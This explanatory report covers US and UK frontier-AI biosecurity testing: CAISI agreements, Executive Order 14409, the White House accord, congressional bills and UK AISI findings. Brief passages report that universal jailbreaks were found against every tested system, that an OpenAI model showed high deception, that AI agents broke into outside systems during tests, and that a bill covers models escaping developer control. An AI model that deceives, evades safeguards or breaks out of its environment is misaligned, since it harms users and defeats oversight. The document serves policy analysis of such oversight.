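In January 2024 some developers began reporting safety test results to the Commerce Department before releasing their models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department required this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain economic powers for national defence. It declined to say which companies had to report. The requirement came from Executive Order 14110 and lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It is unclear what officials learned about biology in the year the requirement lasted.

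Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised the centre, so an administration could close it without a vote. A draft bill of June 2026 would have established it in law and authorised $100 million a year for three years. The centre was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", ExecutiveGov reports.

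*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a shift in federal attention from the safety of AI systems to security threats such as cyberattacks. Biological risks were still included in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including help with biological weapons, together with agencies that have the relevant expertise. The plan also called for an enforced requirement that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists both national security assessments and biosecurity measures among its priorities. The plan did not require developers to submit models for testing.

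### What CAISI gets from the companies

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI test models before public release, continue testing them afterward and do research with the companies. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none.

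CAISI's testers therefore rarely face the refusals that limited the human studies of 2024. They can also draw on federal weapons expertise that companies lack. Most of it is outside the Commerce Department, so evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's tests and give feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that CAISI convenes. A biologist with a security clearance could compare a model's answer with classified assessments of what attackers find difficult, which few company testers can do.

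By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that companies had still not released. That is about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024, so few can have been long studies with human participants. NIST did not say in its announcement how many covered biology, and CAISI does not appear to have published biology results from this programme beyond its joint work with Britain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

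Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the dangerous questions that a model answers well would help an attacker. But CAISI could publish how many biology evaluations it has run, and how many led a developer to change a model, without revealing those questions. Outsiders need these figures to tell whether the 40 evaluations made any model safer.

Some developers want testing to be mandatory. On the day of the June order, OpenAI called for CAISI to be required to test the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article attributes this partly to real safety concerns and partly to business interests, because large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones, and cheap Chinese open models might lose access to the American market. A commercial motive would not make the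 proposal wrong, but legislators should check how it would affect smaller developers.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, collect the responses of specialists at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and set out the provisions. The process for a new model has four steps:

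1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified benchmarks of advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can let the government assess a model against the threshold. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
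4. The government helps the developer choose the partners that will get early access.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. By its express terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). The article adds that companies may find it hard to refuse, because refusal could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny.

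The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the review could still miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. For biology, the criteria are the most obvious problem, because the order's benchmarks do not measure biological ability.

The length of the review would also matter if the government added biology. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but the president pulled it in May over concerns that the delay would weaken American companies against Chinese competitors, according to Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Ninety days would have been enough for an eight-week laboratory trial and about a month of analysis, if researchers had recruited the participants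 beforehand. An early draft would also have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. If partners had the model for a month before its public release, for example, the developer could let government testers continue during that month. CAISI's agreements also allow work after release. Testing can therefore last longer than 30 days, but the order does not guarantee the extra time.

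### Why the order starts with cyber

Theo Bearman of IAPS objects to the narrow threshold. He wants the government to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a model's ability to speed up AI research, so that officials notice other risks before they materialise. His colleague Joe O'Brien adds that companies use their most capable models internally, often long before release, and might never release some of them, so a review tied to release would miss those models.

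Starting with cyber made sense. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware. The biology evidence for the same model was much less alarming, since nobody in Anthropic's trial used it to write a virus protocol that would have worked. Testers can also measure most hacking ability on computers, but they need a laboratory to find out whether a biological design works.

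A preview is also more useful against cyberattacks than against biological threats. Matthew Ferren describes the order as an attempt to give defenders time to find and patch weaknesses before attackers get a similar model. He doubts that this will be easy, because many organisations are slow to install patches, but the logic is sound. Biology has no equivalent of a patch that a hospital could install within a month. Early access to a model with dangerous biological abilities would help mainly if the developer used the time to strengthen its safeguards or decided not to release the model.

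Ferren's colleague Vinh Nguyen warns that too narrow a definition of a covered model would leave dangerous capabilities unreviewed, while too broad a definition would use up the government's small supply of qualified evaluators. His own definition would include systems at the state of the art in scientific reasoning, so he would not limit it to cyber capabilities either.

These arguments justify building the cyber benchmarks first, but they are less convincing as reasons to leave biology out of the designation altogether. CAISI already has agreements, evaluators and access to unprotected models, so the NSA could designate a model on CAISI's advice even if the NSA's own benchmarks covered only hacking. This would add little work for any model that CAISI was already testing.

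Despite the omission, a cyber threshold would probably catch most of the language models that cause concern in biology. The leading general models tend to be strong at both programming and biology, and good programming is part of what lets an agent run specialised biological tools. The threshold would miss specialised biological models, such as the genome model Evo 2, because they can't hack. It might also miss a language model trained mainly for drug discovery.

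The order does not call for a biology test, even for a model that qualifies. The designation gives the government a chance to look at the model, but CAISI must rely on its separate agreement with the developer to test it for biological risks.

### The unpublished framework and a forced suspension

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmarks and the framework for access. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is not classified, but the White House had not released it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

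The White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found that there was still no public definition of a covered model and no public criteria for trusted partners. It objected that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposed that research centres with long-term government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money.

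Developers cannot train their models on secret questions, which is an advantage over public benchmarks. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the rules. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on withheld data, according to ExecutiveGov. For biology, the most useful disclosure would be whether the framework provides for biology tests at all, which officials could say without revealing any questions.

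The government can also block access to a model without a licensing law. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, export restrictions forced Anthropic to halt access to two models, which AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes as the company's most advanced. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Congressional Research Service links the restrictions to advanced cyber capabilities and suggests that Congress examine how they might affect companies' compliance with the voluntary review.

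If a developer hands over a model for testing, the result might now lead to a suspension, which gives the developer a reason to fix problems early but also a reason to volunteer less. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that the administration could use a government role in choosing trusted partners against companies it is in conflict with. Tom's Hardware cites Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department as a reason to take this concern seriously. A published threshold would help with both problems, because developers would know in advance what result might lead to action, and officials would find it harder to treat an unpopular company differently.

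### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the one-page document, which has four layers of control:

- Technical controls to monitor models during training and use, in areas that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
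- An internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the whole arrangement.

The accord therefore explicitly covers biosecurity, unlike the June order. But it does not specify how a company should measure a biological risk or what result would be unacceptable. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so a company with weak biology tests could still pass its audit.

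The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open later laws or regulations based on the same measures.

On 3 December, two months after the companies signed the accord, they and the administration agreed on the first deadlines. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the January date.

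Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes more of the White House statement. By the end of December, the companies are to announce a plan for controls that monitor models' alignment in areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity". The stated purpose is to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. That fits the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, better than the main concern in biology, which is that a model that behaves as intended might help a malicious user. The accord itself also refers to monitoring capabilities, so a company could satisfy it with uplift tests, but the December plan does not clearly call for them.

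Sanger (2026), a journalist who covers national security, finds that the accord closely resembles the commitments many of the same companies made to President Biden in July 2023. Both rely on companies to monitor themselves because regulation cannot keep up with new models. The accord is more specific about how a company should organise its oversight. The companies also agreed, Sanger reports, to place outside experts with the power to raise an alarm in their development process, a measure with no equivalent in the 2023 commitments.

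In another respect, the accord is less demanding than the 2023 commitments, which included sharing information about risks with governments. Under the accord, the internal team and the outside auditor report to the company's board, and none of the four layers includes reporting to the government. CAISI's agreements partly fill this gap for the companies that have signed them.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argues that internal controls and outside audits now are better than waiting years for an international agreement. There is some evidence that companies act on bad results when no law requires them to. Shortly before the accord, OpenAI stopped work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it showed high levels of deception, but OpenAI chose the measure and decided what counted as too high. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the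 Biden administration recognised at the time that pledges would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. Buchanan has since consulted for Anthropic and other companies, and thinks the need for federal action is clearer now.

### Three proposals in Congress

Three major proposals before Congress would replace some of these promises with duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article for Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

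| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in early December 2026 | Introduced in July; now under revision | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December |
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat), with Jay Obernolte (Republican) on the first version | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
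| How the government can block a model | Suspension by the Commerce Secretary for an "imminent catastrophic risk", in the July version | Refusal of the approval that every advanced model needs | A decision by the Commerce Secretary that release is unacceptably dangerous |
| How summaries describe the danger | Catastrophic risk | Dangerous advanced models | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security |

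Hashim and colleagues do not mention biology in their comparison. The announcement of the SAFE AI outline, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not mention it either. A biological weapon would fit any of the broad descriptions in the table, but what developers have to test will depend on the legal definitions and later technical standards. If those standards leave biology to the evaluator's discretion, companies could meet them with tests of very different quality, as they could with the 2023 commitments.

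The FRONTIER Act relies most on competition between evaluators. The government would license private organisations to verify that developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risks, and could revoke the licence of any organisation whose work failed in practice. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a statute can be amended. This may work for cyberattacks, which are common enough to expose a poor verifier. Biological attacks are so rare that a verifier could use weak tests for years without a visible failure. For biology, the government would have to check the tests directly, for instance by determining what size of effect they can detect.

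The July version of the bill also set a high bar for intervention. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Because a biology test can show what people are able to do with a model but not that anyone is about to do it, the developer's lawyer could argue that even a very bad result did not make the risk imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have tools it can use earlier.

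Trahan published a summary of her revision on 19 November. The revision would keep state laws that offer more protection, whereas the July version would have barred states from adding new audit and incident-reporting requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hashim and colleagues say the revised act contains no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

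The MONITOR Act would make the clearest change, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model. If a biology test were inconclusive, the regulator could withhold approval until someone ran a better one. Of the three proposals, only this one would generally put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's policy did in 2025. It could also delay a useful model for months over a risk that nobody had demonstrated, so the regulator would need to say in advance what evidence is enough.

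Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal or external use, which would address O'Brien's concern about models that never reach the public. They could run benchmarks and agentic tests and see the chat logs, but would still need outside laboratories and volunteers for a wet-lab trial. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. That is a long delay, given that the mid-2025 models tested by Hong and colleagues are already well out of date.

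Other proposals name biology explicitly. Anthropic's draft bill, which the company confirmed in October, would let the government block a model over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. The June suspension supports his argument, because the draft would bar agencies other than Commerce from repeating it. But requiring a judge would also protect companies from arbitrary action, which is a reasonable aim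 after a suspension with no published threshold.

Under Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework, NIST would write standards for risks including chemical and biological threats, with independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Representative Nathaniel Moran has introduced a narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would require developers of designated models to report dangerous capabilities and incidents, including biological threats, within seven days of discovery, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Depending on its final definitions, the bill could require developers to report a worrying test result, which the California and New York laws do not.

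Congress is unlikely to settle these questions quickly. The current session ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new majorities at 259 or more seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump, who has resisted measures that might slow the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), could veto a bill. If every member voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

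### Which result would force anyone to act

As of early December 2026, the federal government is not obliged to act on any biology test result, and no federal law requires a developer to change or withhold a model because of one. Suppose that in January 2027 CAISI tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off and finds that trained biologists using it can write virus protocols without a critical failure. That would be much worse than any result Anthropic has published.

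If testing found a biological risk in a model, Executive Order 14409 would not make it a covered model unless it also crossed the NSA's cyber threshold. CAISI could warn the developer, and specialists from other agencies could discuss the finding through TRAINS. A developer that had signed the accord would have promised to monitor biological risks and fix problems in its controls, but would face no federal penalty for deciding that its existing controls were good enough. It could then release the model, subject to European rules and to any promises in the safety framework that California and New York require.

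The government could still intervene, perhaps by trying export restrictions again or by putting pressure on a company that wants federal contracts. Its decision would depend on how officials viewed the result and the company, so a developer could not predict which score would lead to action. A result above the cyber threshold has a more definite consequence, because the NSA can then designate the model, but designation only leads to a request for access.

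Among the proposed laws, the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A test result could not trigger such an order, because the incident must happen outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast. By contrast, the regulator could refuse approval under the MONITOR Act, or block the release under the SAFE AI Act if the model failed a federal standard that covered biology.

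The federal government responded faster to evidence about AI's cyber capabilities than to evidence about its biology capabilities. The executive order came about two months after Mythos Preview demonstrated its software capabilities, while models have outscored most expert virologists since April 2025 without any new federal duty. Part of that difference is justified, because real software vulnerabilities are stronger evidence of danger than exam scores. The laboratory evidence is too thin to support an automatic ban at any particular score, but it would support a more modest rule requiring developers to report a worrying biology result to CAISI before release and explain in writing what they will do about it. A developer with good safeguards could comply in a few days, and officials would no longer depend on companies to volunteer the result.

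## United Kingdom: a government testing institute and a biosecurity laboratory

Britain's testing institute, UK AISI, is larger and better funded than its American counterpart, CAISI, but depends just as much on developers' cooperation. It had about 100 staff in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The government had backed it with £360 million, apparently over several years, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that in October the government announced another £120 million for UK AISI.

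UK AISI has tested AI models since November 2023. When ministers gave the institute its present name in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons first among its examples of the risks the institute would focus on. It also included a commitment to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

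### Biology results up to late 2025

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public summary of two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The institute chose to show general trends rather than compare companies, so readers cannot tell which models most need stronger safeguards.

For biology, the institute used a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. It also tested troubleshooting, and some of those questions included photographs like those a confused beginner might take.

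| Test | Experts' score | Best models by late 2025 | When a model first beat the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | About 61% | Early 2024 |
| Troubleshooting in text | 44% | About 83% | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting with images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts | Mid-2025 |

The institute says the best models are up to 60% better than experts on the biology questions and almost 90% better at troubleshooting. These are relative differences, which the table converts into approximate scores.

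The experts had doctorates or equivalent professional experience, which the institute says could be four years in biosecurity policy. If many of them were policy specialists, the comparison would make the models look stronger than they are on questions about laboratory work. Language models also graded the troubleshooting answers, and the institute says it is still working on how to check such graders.

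In another set of tests, models wrote protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. A protocol that scored below 5 out of 10 lacked something essential and would not have worked. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute had a laboratory carry out some of them to check the scores. These trials are stronger evidence than a written exam, but they show only that the instructions worked, not that a novice could follow them.

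The institute also ran a human uplift study of protocol writing. Non-experts with language models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The practical size of the effect depends on the success rate without a model, which is not reported in the main text. An odds ratio of 4.7 would more than triple a success rate of 10%, to about 34%, but would less than double a rate of 50%, to 82%.

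The main text does not give the number of participants either. If each person wrote one protocol, an interval that narrow would require at least 130 or so people in each group, so either the study was large or participants wrote several protocols each. The result is close to the odds ratio of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found two months later on other computer tasks, so there is now fairly good evidence that models help novices a great deal with written biology.

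The evidence on hands-on work is much weaker. The institute says that in its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But the main text gives no sample size and no control group result, so these findings do not measure uplift. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, many novices learned cell culture without a model, and participants who used models more showed no sign of doing better at it. Use and success may be linked in the institute's studies only because keen participants both ask more questions and work harder.

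Transformer's headline, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, is stronger than the published evidence supports. Novices with a model can produce better plans, but the institute has not published enough to show how much better they do in the lab.

When designing plasmids, the small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, AI agents could find the necessary sequences in online databases from general instructions. They struggled to complete a whole design, for example because they joined sequences in the wrong order. The institute still thought AI help might cut such work from weeks to days.

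### How well the safeguards held

The institute's experts also attack companies' safeguards and tell the companies what they find. By December 2025 they had found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they had tested. Finding one for biological misuse took an expert about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

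That comparison covers only two models, but the institute found that biological safeguards improved more widely after several companies added layers of protection. It saw much less progress on open-weight models. More capable models were not reliably better protected, so a company's effort on safeguards seems to matter more than a model's capability. The institute cautions that an answer obtained through a jailbreak may be wrong, or useless to a novice.

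The UK AI Security Institute does not appear to have published comparable biology results in 2026. The individual model evaluations it published that spring, such as its test of GPT-5.5, concerned hacking. In July, the UK government promised a second trends report within 12 months, partly to inform policy on AI and biology (*UK Biological Security Strategy*, 2026).

The institute has also been more open about human studies of hacking than about those of biology. It commissioned a randomised trial with 157 participants, which RAND published in full as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Publishing the sample sizes and control-group results of the biology studies would not help an attacker.

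### Testing by permission

Under voluntary agreements, developers give UK AISI access to models before release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the UK was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

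Within weeks, that access was in doubt. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The institute did not lose all access, however. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

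On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says that testing had resumed after the Trump administration blocked it. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

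The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. British regulators also cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release they consider too risky, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026). If UK AISI found that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it could warn the developer and ministers, but no regulator could order the company to delay the release.

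In January 2025 the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). By August 2026 there was still no dedicated AI law. Narayan said ministers would consider one if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. The government defends waiting by arguing that regulating AI according to how people use it leaves room for innovation, while existing regulators handle the risks in their own sectors. This approach suits medicine or finance better than biological weapons, because no sector regulator supervises would-be attackers.

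In November a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and UK AISI would supply the technical evidence. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses the committee found, including the lack of defined risk thresholds.

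Keeping the two bodies separate makes sense, since developers may share more with testers who cannot punish them. A law could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but it could not give British testers access to a model that an American company had decided, or been told, to keep in the United States.

### What the AI Biosecurity Lab will do

In late October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab as the largest part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, the total given in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The other £65 million is for biological surveillance and for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, against priority pathogens. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the government's account of who will contribute to the Lab:

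| Contributor | Commitment |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research, and possible access to Gemini and specialised science models |
| Basecamp Research, a British company | Access to its biological models, and technical expertise |

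The Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes to attract philanthropic money as well. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and develop countermeasures faster. Its broader mission includes preventing threats, but its first tasks do not include testing whether AI models help attackers.

The government thinks AI could make biological harm easier to cause but can also strengthen defences against it. Its July strategy paper says that new technology gives people cheaper access to the skills and knowledge needed for high-risk research, and is changing faster than policy can adapt. Earlier detection allows an earlier response, and the government favours metagenomics, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one suspected pathogen, because it may reveal a new or engineered organism.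 Britain already has some of this capacity through a hospital project that has grown to 18 sites. In that project, metagenomics identified severe respiratory infections in seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests.

Some outside specialists also expect trouble soon. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that develops AI tests, predicted a "Mythos moment" for biology within a year. This is one person's forecast, but it helps explain why defences appeal to a government that cannot control the models.

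The Lab mostly works on limiting the damage from outbreaks, while the tests measure how much AI models could help attackers. Better detection and faster vaccines reduce harm whatever the cause of an outbreak, and would be worth having even if models gave attackers no help. The Lab is therefore a sensible investment while the evidence on uplift is uncertain, but the government would still need to decide what to do if a test showed that a particular model was dangerous.

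The two kinds of work are connected by timing. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a capability but attackers cannot yet use it cheaply. In December 2025 it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. New vaccines and surveillance systems usually take longer to build, so a government that waited for conclusive evidence of uplift would probably start too late.

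The £120 million for UK AISI is more directly relevant to the unanswered questions about uplift. It is worth about $160 million at the exchange rate in Bloomberg's report on the announcement. A 500-person laboratory trial would use less than 4% of that if it cost as much per participant as the 2025 trial. The government has not announced such a trial, but the funding should be enough for one.

### Depending on the companies under test

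Two-thirds of the Lab's headline £300 million comes from companies whose models UK AISI tests. Most of their share is in kind, including credits that the Lab can spend only on the contributing company's own models, not on laboratory equipment, salaries or a competitor's product. The credits may also cost the company less than their face value if its prices include a profit margin. The £100 million of public money is therefore a better guide to what the Lab can do independently.

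The Lab is a separate organisation and will not regulate anyone, so the arrangement does not give the companies control over UK AISI's tests. Ministers, however, have a conflict of interest. If UK AISI reported a serious problem with a model, restricting its developer might jeopardise the credits and access that a national biosecurity programme had come to rely on. Personal links could add to the suspicion of favouritism. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) notes that Matt Clifford, who praised the Lab on Anthropic's behalf, is a former AI adviser to the prime minister.

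Access might also end for reasons unrelated to Britain, as the dispute over new models in September showed. A surveillance system that relied on one American model could lose an important component during an outbreak. The government could reduce both risks by publishing the terms of the companies' commitments, securing access for several years and requiring the Lab's essential tools to work with more than one supplier. Open-weight models could be a backup for work that does not need the best model.

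### Common standards between governments

Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and several other countries have set up institutes similar to UK AISI. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns that each government may develop its own standards and leave companies with overlapping tests. Governments formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024, and its joint exercises have included tests of models in several languages and of AI agents. The best-documented joint testing in biology is the work the American and British institutes did in 2024.

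Britain now wants to lead on wider standards. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a release of 1 December 2026, 10 Downing Street promised that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The proposed principles include openness about risks and independent checks on developers. They focus mainly on keeping control of AI systems that can improve themselves, and the release does not mention biology tests.

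A useful standard for biology could cover how testers make comparisons and leave each government's questions secret. Governments could agree on who counts as an expert, how long participants get, what a control group may use and how graders judge a protocol. If one model scores 60% above UK AISI's experts and another beats SecureBio's virologists, other governments currently can't use those results to compare the two models, because the tests used different questions and different people.

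## Who sees the results: information sharing from 2023 to 2026

A common standard would help only people who can see the results, and most results of biology tests never become public. By December 2026, more than three years after the White House commitments on sharing information about risks, such information was moving through five main channels:

| Channel | What passes | Who receives it | What stays hidden |
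|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | Scores, summaries of human trials, the developer's conclusions | Anyone | Test questions, chat logs, redacted passages |
| Private results from government institutes | Findings about unreleased models and weak safeguards | The developer | Almost everything except occasional summaries |
| Classified findings | Results of tests in classified settings | Officials with security clearance | Usually even whether a finding exists |
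| Frontier Model Forum | Ways around safeguards, threats, worrying capabilities | Member companies | Individual cases and how many there were |
| Briefings by independent evaluators | Test results and advice on reading them | Officials and developers | The questions and most of what the evaluators tell officials |

Developers decide most of what enters these channels, apart from the incident reports and risk assessments that European and state laws require.

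### What the channels carry

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, reach the most people but vary widely in what they disclose. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares four developers that said their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities and that they had responded with safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had outlined how their safeguards worked and published decent evidence that they were robust. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were. Once a developer concedes that a model may be dangerous, its case for release depends on the safeguards, so Google DeepMind and xAI had left out what outsiders most needed to check.

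When CAISI and UK AISI share results privately, a developer can fix a weak safeguard before attackers learn of it, but another company whose model has the same weakness may not be told. Developers also share information with officials. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary, often informal briefings on new capabilities, emerging threats or early red-teaming results.

Informal contact can work badly in a crisis. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, the June 2026 suspension followed back-channel talks in which officials raised doubts about Claude Fable's safeguards. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. There is no established procedure for biology either.

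Classified findings are the hardest for outsiders to assess. A developer whose staff lack clearance might learn only that a result is worrying, which doesn't help much in fixing the model. Even the unclassified federal review framework has not been published.

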